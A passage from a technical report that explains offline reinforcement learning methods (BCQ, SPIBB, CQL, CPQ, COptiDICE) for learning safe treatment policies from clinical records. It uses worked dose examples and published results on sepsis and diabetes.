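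$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a:\; \hat{\pi}_b(s,a)\, \ge\, \kappa} Q(s,a)$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$, the rule excludes the high dose, whose share is 0.002, and the policy chooses the low dose. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the rule allows the high dose, and the policy chooses it. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the rule excludes both the high dose and the medium dose, which has a share of 0.098.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), counts patients instead of using shares. The baseline is the existing policy, which here means clinicians' practice. The main version has five steps:

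1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the records.
2. Mark every pair of state and treatment with fewer than $N$ recorded uses.
3. Keep the baseline's probability for each marked pair.
4. Give the rest of the probability in each state to the unmarked treatment with the highest Q-value.
5. Recalculate the Q-values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

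With $N = 10$, SPIBB keeps the high dose at 0.2% and assigns the other 99.8% to the low dose. The AI Clinician's cut-off removes rare treatments, whereas SPIBB gives them as often as clinicians did, on the reasoning that two patients are too few to justify giving the dose more or less often.

A variant uses the baseline's probability as an upper limit. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that this variant removes a marked treatment whose estimated value is poor. If both high-dose patients had died, the main version would still give that dose to 0.2% of patients, while the variant would give it to none.

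Soft-SPIBB replaces the fixed count with a budget. In the notation of Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, with the report's symbols, the policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(s,a) - \pi_b(s,a)\big| \le \epsilon$$

in every state, where $e(s,a)$ bounds the error in what the records reveal about that treatment. Suppose $e$ is one over the square root of the number of patients. A budget of 0.01 then allows the policy to move about 7% of patients from the low to the medium dose, or 1.4% from the low to the high dose. Unlike a plain divergence limit, this charges more for changes that rest on little evidence.

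SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline. The count $N$ must be large enough for the guarantee to hold but small enough to leave room for improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* reports that 10 was the best compromise in its experiments. In the example, $N = 100$ would also freeze the medium dose, because its 98 patients fall just below that threshold.

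The original proof also assumes that the baseline policy is known. Satija and colleagues cite a later proof that allows an estimated baseline, which matters in medicine because the clinicians' policy always has to be estimated.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar treatments

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the Q-values and leaves every treatment available. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error, so that training minimises

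$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat{\pi}_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the usual Bellman target, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, not the learning rate. The first term lowers the Q-values of treatments drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the designer chooses, and the second raises the Q-values of treatments that clinicians gave. Together they lower the Q-value of a treatment that is common under $\mu$ but rare in the records.

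When each state and treatment has its own entry in a table, the size of the penalty follows from setting the derivative to zero. For one treatment $a$ in one state,

$$\alpha\big(\mu(a) - \hat{\pi}_b(a)\big) + \hat{\pi}_b(a)\big(Q(a) - y(a)\big) = 0$$

and therefore

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\hat{\pi}_b(a)} - 1\right)$$

If $\mu$ is uniform over the three doses, $\mu(a)$ is 1/3. For the high dose, the bracket is 0.333/0.002 − 1, or about 166. For the low dose, it is slightly negative, so the low dose gains a little.

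| Dose | Share of patients | Recorded survival | Q-value at α = 0.001 | Q-value at α = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Medium | 0.098 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| High | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.669 |

At $\alpha = 0.001$, the high dose's value falls to about 0.83 and is still the best. At $\alpha = 0.002$, it falls to about 0.67 and the low dose is best. The switch happens at about $\alpha = 0.0012$.

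Even the weaker penalty corrects the earlier decision. It lowers the fluid's value from 0.80 to 0.70, so the vasopressor again has the higher value. The same $\alpha$ can be large enough to correct one decision but too small to correct the next.

The low dose now has a Q-value slightly above its recorded survival. CQL may overestimate individual treatments in this way, especially common ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that it does not overestimate the policy's expected value in each state, provided that $\alpha$ is large enough and $\mu$ equals the policy under evaluation. In their robot simulations, CQL's estimates stayed below the returns its policies achieved, while the methods they compared it with tended to overestimate.

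In practice, $\mu$ usually gives more weight to treatments with higher current Q-values. The most common version does this by replacing the first term of the penalty with $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. Before any penalty, the weights in the example are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, which is close to uniform. On a larger reward scale, they would concentrate on the high dose.

Lowering values is closely related to limiting divergence. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL maximises the estimated return minus $\alpha$ times a measure of the policy's distance from what clinicians did. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this measure as the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_a \pi^2/\pi_b - 1$. It is 0.11 for always giving the low dose, 9.2 for the medium dose and 499 for the high dose, so it rises much more steeply than the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

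### A safety setting the data do not fix

Each method that uses outcomes can recommend the high dose or avoid it, depending on a number that someone has to choose.

| Method | Setting | High dose favoured | High dose held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Weight on better decisions, η | 50: given 98% of the time | 3: given 0.4% of the time |
| BCQ | Minimum share, κ | 0.001: always given | 0.01: excluded |
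| SPIBB | Minimum count, N | 2: always given | 10: stays at 0.2% |
| CQL, uniform μ | Penalty strength, α | 0.001: always given | 0.002: low dose wins |

A stricter setting also blocks improvements, so it isn't automatically safer. Suppose 83 of the 98 patients on the medium dose (85%) had survived, and the medium dose really is better. CQL would then recommend the high dose below $\alpha = 0.0009$, the medium dose from there up to about 0.015, and the low dose above that.

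Values of $\alpha$ don't transfer between studies either. With the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 and −100, the switch from the high to the low dose would come at $\alpha = 0.24$ instead of 0.0012. The choice of $\mu$ matters too. If $\mu$ matches a policy that always gives the high dose, even $\alpha = 0.001$ cuts that dose to 0.50.

A larger dataset also needs a different $\alpha$. Suppose the records grow to 100,000 patients in the same proportions, and 180 of the 200 on the high dose survive. That would be good evidence that the high dose beats the low one. But CQL's penalty depends on the high dose's share of the records, which is still 0.002, so at $\alpha = 0.002$ the dose's value under CQL is only 0.57.

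Kumar and colleagues point out that the $\alpha$ needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, so someone has to lower it. Someone would also have to lower BCQ's threshold, whereas SPIBB would now let the policy use the high dose. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses an algorithm that also subtracts a penalty from the Q-values, but bases the penalty on counts.

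Kumar and colleagues' theory gives a formula for a sufficient $\alpha$, but it depends on how noisy outcomes are, which nobody knows exactly. Their program tuned $\alpha$ automatically for continuous control and used fixed values for discrete choices.

Researchers with a simulator can try several settings and keep the best, but with patient records they have to compare settings on held-out data. A held-out fifth of the 1,000 patients would include neither of the two high-dose patients 64% of the time, so it would usually provide no evidence about the dose where the settings differ most.

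A comparison on real records shows that a policy can follow a strict rule and still differ widely from clinicians. Chun trained behaviour cloning, CQL and BCQ on hourly vasopressor decisions from 54,551 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. All three gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures. Behaviour cloning and CQL closely matched clinicians' distribution of doses, while BCQ matched it less well. This is consistent with BCQ's rule, under which how often clinicians chose a treatment doesn't matter once it passes the threshold. The confidence intervals for the policies' estimated values overlapped, so the comparison didn't establish which policy was best.

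### CQL on records where passive treatment dominates

Nambiar and colleagues tested what happens when the common treatment is often the wrong one. Their KDD paper was an early test of CQL on large clinical datasets. In 2023, most research on treatment policies still used ordinary Q-learning networks with no protection against unfamiliar treatments.

The main dataset came from the Singapore Diabetes Registry and covered 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes. At each visit the policy chose among 13 options: no change, a higher dose, a lower dose, or a new drug of one of ten kinds. The reward was 1 if HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was at or below 7% at the next visit. An episode of dangerously low blood sugar carried a cost of 2, and a complication or death carried a cost of 4.

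Doctors chose "no change" at 64% of visits and the rarest option at 0.01%. They also made no change at 51% of visits where HbA1c was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect clinical inertia, a failure to step up treatment when a patient needs it.

They worried that CQL would learn the same inertia, so they tried weakening the penalty and resampling the training data to repeat records of rare treatments and drop some records of common ones. Sampling within each treatment leaves its pattern of outcomes unchanged. If resampling multiplies a treatment's share by $w$, the penalty in the table-based case becomes $\alpha(\mu/(w\hat{\pi}_b) - 1)$, so a rare treatment loses less value.

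Each policy was trained three times on different splits of the patients. Its value was estimated by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment the new policy would probably have chosen. The resampled version in the table repeated some records and dropped others. The last column covers one of four safety rules, the one that forbids starting a sulphonylurea (a type of diabetes drug) in patients over 70.

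| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Treatment stepped up when HbA1c was above 7% | Estimated value | Followed the over-70 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 | 98.1% |
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 | 98.7% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 | 98.4% |
| CQL, resampled | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 | 93.1% |
| Ordinary Q-learning network | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 | 93.1% |

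The penalty changed what the policy recommended. Without it, the network matched doctors' choices at 1.5% of visits and recommended adding or increasing drugs almost every time HbA1c was high. The column on stepping up treatment can't measure quality by itself, because it counts every increase as appropriate.

The evidence for better health is weaker. Nambiar and colleagues conclude that resampling works better than weakening the penalty, but the difference between 5.7 and 5.5 is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.0). The clinicians' score is also an estimate, with a standard deviation of 3.5, for a slightly randomised version of their policy.

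Resampling also reduced compliance with the over-70 safety rule to the level of the unprotected network. In the 1,000-patient example, resampling the three doses to equal shares would remove CQL's penalty, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The high dose's estimated value would return to 1.00, the highest of the three, based on two patients, each copied more than 160 times.

To enforce the safety rules, Nambiar and colleagues added a filter that removes forbidden options when the policy is in use and picks the highest-valued option that remains. The filter hardly changed the results of CQL at $\alpha = 1.0$, which already followed each rule at least 98.7% of the time, but it lowered the resampled policy's estimated value from 5.7 to 4.7.

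A repeat of the work used 18,923 intensive care stays for sepsis from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The most common choice, at 27% of steps, was the lowest level of both. Estimated values on a scale from −1 to 1 were 0.095 for clinicians, 0.175 for CQL at $\alpha = 1.0$, 0.203 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.210 with resampling. The differences among the CQL versions were again no larger than the variation between runs. Agreement with clinicians was 30% at $\alpha = 1.0$ and 31% at $\alpha = 0.1$, so making the penalty ten times weaker didn't move the policy away from what clinicians did.

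Later studies routinely compare other methods with CQL. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment for testing treatment policies, includes CQL and a "guarded" version of it that restricts states as well as treatments.

### Whether closeness preserves mistakes

All these methods face the objection that if doctors often do the wrong thing, a policy that has to resemble them will do it too. The diabetes results support this objection, since CQL at $\alpha = 1.0$ stepped up treatment slightly less often than the doctors did (37.8% against 40.3%). SPIBB's guarantee that a policy will be no worse than current practice is similarly of little use where current practice is poor.

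Defenders of these methods can reply that a policy may choose the best of the common treatments, and that only behaviour cloning has to reproduce how often doctors chose each one. Doctors did change something at nearly half of the visits with high HbA1c, so the records contain plenty of examples of the more active choice.

Simulations support the reply. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded an expert robot controller that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other movements. BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy controller, while plain imitation did poorly.

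Values also allow a policy to combine good parts of different trajectories. Kumar and colleagues tested this on mazes where the records contained useful parts of routes that the policy had to join. Behaviour cloning scored 0 on all four medium and large mazes, while CQL scored 61 and 54 on the medium ones and about 15 on the large ones. By analogy, a treatment policy could combine one doctor's skill in giving early fluids with another's in reducing the vasopressor later.

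The benefit has limits. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert data with random data in two robot tasks and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. The benefit also depends on the better treatment being in the records.

The objection is therefore strongest where clinicians uniformly choose the wrong treatment, or where they rarely use the better one. In those cases, a restriction loose enough to allow the better treatment also allows poorly tested ones, and the records alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

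### One behaviour policy from many clinicians

All four kinds of closeness compare the new policy with a single behaviour policy, which combines the decisions of many clinicians. Chun lists differences between individual doctors and between institutions among the things a cloned policy averages, so the average may describe care that nobody gave.

Suppose half the doctors treat low blood pressure with fluid at every step and the other half with a vasopressor. If the state doesn't include past treatment, the pooled policy gives each treatment with 50% probability at each step. Over three steps, a policy that copies it perfectly gives 75% of patients a mix of the two treatments, although no doctor mixed them.

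A network that predicts a dose as a single number has a similar problem. If half the doctors give 0.05 µg/kg/min and the other half 0.25, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.15, which none of them used.

Frequency thresholds can also exclude a treatment that a minority of doctors use consistently. If only one doctor in 20 uses a particular dose, but always uses it and sees as many patients as the others, that dose makes up 5% of the pooled decisions. A threshold of 10% removes it, even though that doctor has used it for years and the records show how those patients did.

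Kumar and colleagues warn that the behaviour policy may be especially hard to estimate when data come from several sources. Levine and colleagues note that CQL has the advantage of needing no explicit model of that policy. But its penalty still depends on how often each action appears in the pooled data, so CQL still blends the policies of the different sources.

Pooling also discards doctors' reasons for a choice. Behaviour cloning and SPIBB would each still give the high dose to two patients in 1,000, but would pick those patients at random.

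## Setting limits on harm with cost constraints

A policy that stays close to clinicians' practice also keeps whatever harm their usual care does. Cost limits restrict harm directly.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with costs and limits. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, define it with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. If $C_{k,t}$ is the $k$-th cost at step $t$ and $\ell_k$ is its limit, the problem is

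$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_{k,t}\Big] \le \ell_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

In sepsis, one cost might count hours of low blood pressure and another hours of irregular heart rhythm. Yan and colleagues argue for separate costs because a reward based on the SOFA score moves patients towards normal readings but does not ensure they are safe along the way.

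The discount factor gives less weight to later harm as well as later reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an hour of harm at step 18 counts as 0.83 of an hour, so patients' actual total harm can exceed the limit even when the discounted total does not. Setting $\gamma = 1$ for the costs avoids this.

### How a limit sets its own penalty

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of harm, but the amount of harm would become known only after training. With a limit, the designer sets the maximum amount of harm in advance, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the policy within it.

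Suppose three treatment plans for septic shock differ in how much vasopressor they use. The cost is the average number of hours of irregular heart rhythm per patient. (All numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Survival | Hours of irregular rhythm | Score at a penalty of 0.03 per hour | Score at 0.05 | Score at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| Moderate | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.610 |
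| Intensive | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.500 |

A penalty of 0.03 selects the intensive plan, and a penalty of 0.05 selects the moderate one. If the intensive plan saved 82% of patients at another hospital, the same 0.05 penalty would select it there, and the hours of irregular rhythm would double even though no one had decided to allow the increase.

The Lagrangian method finds the penalty from the limit. Write $V_R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return, $V_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $\lambda \ge 0$ for the penalty, called the multiplier:

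$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi) - \ell\big)$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of $L$ is $V_R(\pi)$, at $\lambda = 0$. So the policy with the highest worst-case $L$ is the one with the highest $V_R(\pi)$ among those that meet the limit. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that $\lambda$ can instead be chosen before the policy if mixtures of policies are allowed and at least one policy is strictly under the limit.

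For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $R - \lambda C$. The algorithm alternates between that and an update of the multiplier with step size $\rho$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(V_C(\pi) - \ell)\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the policy's cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. With a limit of 1.2 hours and $\rho = 0.02$, the example starts at $\lambda = 0$ with the intensive plan, which is 0.8 hours over the limit. Each round therefore adds 0.016 to $\lambda$, and after three rounds $\lambda$ is 0.048 and the moderate plan scores higher. That plan is 0.2 hours under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.004 a round until the intensive plan scores higher again.

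The multiplier oscillates around 0.04, and the algorithm chooses the intensive plan in about one round in five. The best solution under this limit is a mixture that gives one patient in five the intensive plan, for an average of 1.2 hours and 76.8% survival. Chemingui and colleagues prove their guarantee for such an average over rounds, but their practical program keeps only the last policy because storing all of them would take too much memory. In the example, the last policy could be the intensive plan, which exceeds the limit by 0.8 hours.

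### Limits on the average, on every state and on the chance of harm

A limit on the expected total does not control how harm is spread among patients. Suppose each of 100 patients has 1 hour of dangerously low blood pressure under policy A, while under policy B, 5 patients have 20 hours each and the other 95 have none. Both policies average 1 hour per patient, so they meet or fail the same limit.

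| Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The average is at most 1 hour | Passes | Passes |
| Nobody has a dangerous hour | Fails | Fails |
| At most 10% of patients have any dangerous hour | Fails (100%) | Passes (5%) |
| At most 1% of patients have more than 4 dangerous hours | Passes (0%) | Fails (5%) |

Most doctors would probably prefer policy A, since 20 hours of low pressure can destroy organs that would survive one hour. An expected-cost limit can reflect that preference if each additional dangerous hour costs more than the last. If a patient's $n$-th dangerous hour costs $2n - 1$, the patient's total cost is the square of the number of dangerous hours, and the average cost becomes 1 for policy A and 20 for policy B. The state must then include the number of dangerous hours so far, which many published state definitions omit.

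A state-wise limit forbids violations at every step. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, define it with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when state $s$ breaks the rule and negative otherwise. They score each state by the worst violation that remains under the best policy:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

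A state is feasible if this number is at most zero, meaning that some policy can avoid every later violation. Their policy maximises reward in feasible states and minimises future violations in the others. Medicine needs the second objective because many patients with septic shock arrive with low blood pressure, which violates the constraint before treatment starts. Patients also respond unpredictably, so few treatments could guarantee that their blood pressure will never drop.

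A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation over a whole course of treatment. Yan and colleagues set one on leaving the range of states and treatments in the records, then replace it with an expected-cost limit, because most algorithms can't handle the probability directly. Let the cost be 1 at each step with a violation. If any violation happens by step $H$, the discounted total is at least $\gamma^H$, so

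$$\Pr(\text{any violation by step } H) \le \frac{V_C(\pi)}{\gamma^H}$$

With a limit of 0.05 and 18 steps, the probability of any violation is at most 6% for $\gamma = 0.99$ but could reach 33% for $\gamma = 0.9$, so the discount factor has to be close to 1. The substitute is also much stricter than the original rule. Policy B has a 5% chance of any violation but an expected count of 1, so it would exceed a limit of 0.05.

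### The cost of treatments that hardly anyone received

The multiplier update requires the policy's expected cost, which offline must be estimated from records of other treatments. As an example, we can add a cost with a limit of 1 hour to the case of the 1,000 patients from the earlier sections, using the variant where the medium dose works better than the low one.

| Dose | Patients | Recorded survival | Average hours of irregular rhythm |
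|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 98 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| High | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |

Neither of the two high-dose patients had an irregular rhythm, which is compatible with a true risk as high as 84%, but a plain Lagrangian method would treat the dose as harmless. Raising $\lambda$ to penalize harm more would lower the scores of the other two doses and leave the high dose at 1.00, making it look even better by comparison.

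A cautious program therefore has to underestimate reward and overestimate cost. Lee and colleagues point out that errors in cost estimates matter more than errors in reward estimates. A policy can still choose well if all its reward estimates are wrong by the same amount, because only their order matters, but the program compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. Suppose ten candidate policies each have a true cost of 1.1 hours, just over the limit, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 hours. The chance that at least one policy appears to meet the limit is 97%.

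Keeping a learned policy close to clinicians' decisions helps only if those decisions met the cost limit. Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the policy that generated the data had a cost of 0.09, a version of SPIBB with a Lagrangian cost limit improved the reward and met the limit more often than an unrestricted method. When the data policy had a cost of 0.11, the SPIBB version, the unrestricted method and plain copying all broke the limit severely.

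Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if the records mix safe and unsafe decisions, a policy that matches them closely must repeat some of the unsafe ones. Training only on the safe records avoids this, but it also discards the decisions that produced the highest rewards.

### Constraints penalised Q-learning

Xu and colleagues' method, constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), handles unfamiliar treatments as if they were harmful. In addition to the usual Q-value for reward, it keeps a second one, $Q_C(s,a)$, for expected future cost.

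1. A generative model learns what recorded treatments look like in each state and flags any treatment that doesn't fit.
2. Training fits $Q_C$ to the recorded costs but raises it for flagged treatments until it is above the limit. The target is 1.5 times the limit.
3. The reward update counts the value of the next treatment only if its $Q_C$ is within the limit. Otherwise it counts zero:

$$Q_R(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbb{1}\{Q_C(s',a') \le \ell\}\; Q_R(s',a')\big]$$

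4. The policy maximises $Q_R$ with the same rule, so a treatment over the limit scores zero.

In the example, the high dose gets a cost of 1.5 hours instead of 0, so it scores zero. The medium dose also scores zero because its recorded cost of 1.2 hours is over the limit, so the policy chooses the low dose.

CPQ does not use a Lagrangian multiplier for the policy because the inflated costs are no longer accurate estimates. Xu and colleagues found that subtracting them from the reward worked badly. Checking a cost against the limit only requires the estimate to fall on the correct side of that limit.

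CPQ gives forbidden treatments a score of zero, which assumes that rewards are never negative. With the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 and −100, a patient with a 40% chance of survival has an expected return of about −20, so a forbidden treatment would score higher than an allowed one. Anyone applying CPQ to sepsis with these rewards has to shift them first so that none are negative. For the sickest patients, every treatment may have an expected cost over the limit. All of them then score zero, and the policy has no basis for choosing the least harmful one.

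Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with the force on the joints as the cost. Half the data came from a safe controller with low rewards and half from an unsafe one with high rewards. CPQ achieved higher rewards than the comparison methods while meeting the cost limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the generative model had wrongly flagged some familiar actions as unfamiliar.

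### COptiDICE

Lee and colleagues' COptiDICE estimates how often patients would be in each state and receive each treatment under the new policy. This is the policy's stationary distribution, $d^\pi(s,a)$. The weight $w(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ compares it with the distribution in the records, $d^D$. The method works as follows:

1. It looks for the distribution with the highest reward, minus a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for moving away from the records. The cost must stay under the limit, and the number of patients in each state must match the number who start there or arrive from other states.
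2. For a given multiplier $\lambda$ and a given value for each state, it computes each treatment's advantage, $e$. This is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, plus the discounted average value of the next state, minus the value of the present one.
3. It turns this advantage into a weight. With one simple choice of penalty, $w = \max(0,\, 1 + e/\alpha)$, so a treatment with no advantage keeps its recorded frequency and a very poor one gets zero.
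4. It estimates the new policy's cost as the average of $w(s,a)\,C(s,a)$ over the records.
5. It replaces that estimate with an upper bound. To find the bound, it reweights the records to make the cost look as high as possible, within a set distance from the original data.
6. It raises $\lambda$ if the upper bound exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.
7. After training, it obtains the policy by cloning the recorded decisions with weights $w$.

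Suppose the new policy gives half the patients the low dose and half the medium dose. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.098 = 5.1, and the estimated cost is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9 hours. The policy seems to meet the limit, and survival rises to 82.5%. COptiDICE can consider this policy because it limits the average cost, while CPQ would never allow it because it checks each treatment separately. But half the estimate depends on 98 patients. If reweighting raises their average from 1.2 to 1.5 hours, the upper bound becomes 1.05, and the policy has to give more patients the low dose.

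In Lee and colleagues' tests, the method met the cost limit more reliably with the upper bound than without it, even on the random problems whose data came from the policy with a cost of 0.11. Without the bound, the method often exceeded the limit in simulated robot tasks, and did so severely when most of the data came from controllers that had also exceeded it. However, the bound lowered the reward when there was little data.

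### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently focused on making these methods train more stably and obey tighter limits. They test the methods on simulated robots and vehicles, where they can run the finished policy and count its violations.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in a popular way of stabilising methods like COptiDICE. It improves rewards, but the resulting weights compare only how often the two policies choose each treatment within a state and no longer account for how often patients reach that state.

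Suppose 2% of recorded patients have fluid overload and spend 10 hours each in danger, while the rest spend none. If 20% of patients develop overload under the new policy, its real cost is 2 hours per patient, but the faulty estimate is still 0.2. Kim and colleagues separately estimate the missing ratio for each state, which is 10 for overload here, and multiply the two weights.

Chemingui and colleagues blame instability on training the value estimates, the policy and the multiplier at once. Their method restricts the multiplier to a few fixed values, usually five between 0 and 5, and draws one every 10 training steps. It draws a multiplier less often if the current policy scores well under it. A policy that breaks the limit scores worst at high multipliers, so the method draws those more often. The method doesn't need a separate estimate of the policy's cost, and it works with any offline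 algorithm.

Keswani and colleagues replace the multiplier with the state-wise rule. For each recorded decision, they train the policy to increase reward if the state is feasible, or to reduce violations if it isn't. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a sequence model with a penalty based on estimated rewards and costs. They report better results than earlier methods across 38 benchmark tasks. Their policy can also adapt to a new cost limit without retraining, which could be useful if hospitals want different limits.

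Chemingui et al. and Keswani et al. used the same eight robot tasks and the same tight limit. The table includes FISOR, an earlier method with state-wise limits.

| Method | Tasks over the limit, Chemingui and colleagues | Tasks over the limit, Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| COptiDICE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| FISOR | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| The team's own method | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

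The results for CPQ differ widely. On a simulated car task, its cost was a fifth of the limit in one study and more than ten times the limit in the other. A policy can also meet the limit without doing anything useful. In Chemingui and colleagues' tests, CPQ stayed within the limit on one task with a reward of zero and on another with a reward below the benchmark's minimum.

Passing on average has the same weakness here as for policy B. A hospital would use one trained policy, which could break the limit even if the average over several training runs doesn't. On a drone task, Chemingui and colleagues' method had an average cost of 0.68 times the limit over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, at least one run must have broken the limit. The same is true of Keswani and colleagues' result on one of their driving tasks (0.65, with a standard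 deviation of 1.10).

### Limits in training and filters at the bedside

A filter checks each recommendation when the policy is in use and blocks any that break a rule. The rule can be as simple as a maximum dose. Keswani and colleagues use a learned filter in their simulations. The policy proposes several actions, the filter removes those predicted to cause a violation, and the program chooses the best remaining action. If none passes, it chooses the least hazardous one. They note that this reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because the predictions come from finite data and the candidates may not include a safe action.

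A fixed dose cap has no such prediction error. A pharmacist can read the rule, test it and change it without retraining the policy, and the cap still works if training went wrong. But it checks one dose at a time, so it won't detect fluid building up over nine acceptable doses unless someone adds a rule for the running total. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, object that a simple cap also doesn't account for differences in patients' drug tolerance.

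A filter can also spoil a plan that depended on the blocked treatment. Suppose a policy gives little fluid now and a high vasopressor dose later, with 80% survival. If a filter blocks the high dose, survival falls to 65%. A policy trained with the same cap would have given more fluid at the start and a lower dose later, with 75% survival. This effect may be why the safety filter in Nambiar and colleagues' diabetes study lowered the resampled policy's estimated value.

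Limits imposed in training take later decisions into account. Yan and colleagues contrast their own method, which restricts the policy during training, with "shielding", which intervenes during use. Their guarantee is probabilistic, applies to the course of treatment as a whole, and depends on a model learned from records, so it doesn't ensure that any particular dose is safe. A hospital could reasonably use both methods and build the bedside rules into training so that the policy accounts for them.

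### Avoiding states with no recovery

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding treatments to avoid instead of the best one to give. A medical dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The method's rule, "treatment security", limits how often a policy may give a treatment according to the treatment's chance of leading to a dead-end. If that chance is 80%, the policy may give the treatment at most 20% of the time.

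Ordinary Q-values can enforce this rule. Suppose the reward is −1 for death and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. Then $Q^*(s,a)$ is minus the lowest risk of death that any later care could achieve. Everyone who enters a dead-end dies, so this risk is at least as high as the chance of entering one. The rule therefore holds if

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q^*(s,a)$$

Fatemi and colleagues trained three neural networks, one to build patient states from the records, one to discover dead-ends and one to confirm them. They report that dead-ends exist in the records of septic patients and that doctors gave treatments different from those classified as secure in the analysis.

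The approach needs no separate cost function, and it leaves the choice among the remaining treatments to doctors. It also needs less evidence, since patient records may be enough to show that a treatment usually ends badly even when they aren't enough to rank the alternatives. But it covers only fatal harm, so it wouldn't rule out a treatment that leaves patients alive with permanent kidney failure.

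Doctors also can't tell from records that no treatment would have worked. If all 40 recorded patients in a state died, the 95% confidence interval for survival still reaches 9%, and that interval applies only to the treatments those patients received. Some may have died because doctors withdrew care, as in the admissions that the AI Clinician team excluded. Treating such a state as hopeless could lead doctors to withdraw care from the next patient too. Overestimated Q-values cause the opposite error, where one lucky survivor on a rare treatment makes a real dead-end look survivable.

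### Where the costs and limits come from

All the methods with cost limits need someone to define the harm and decide how much is acceptable.

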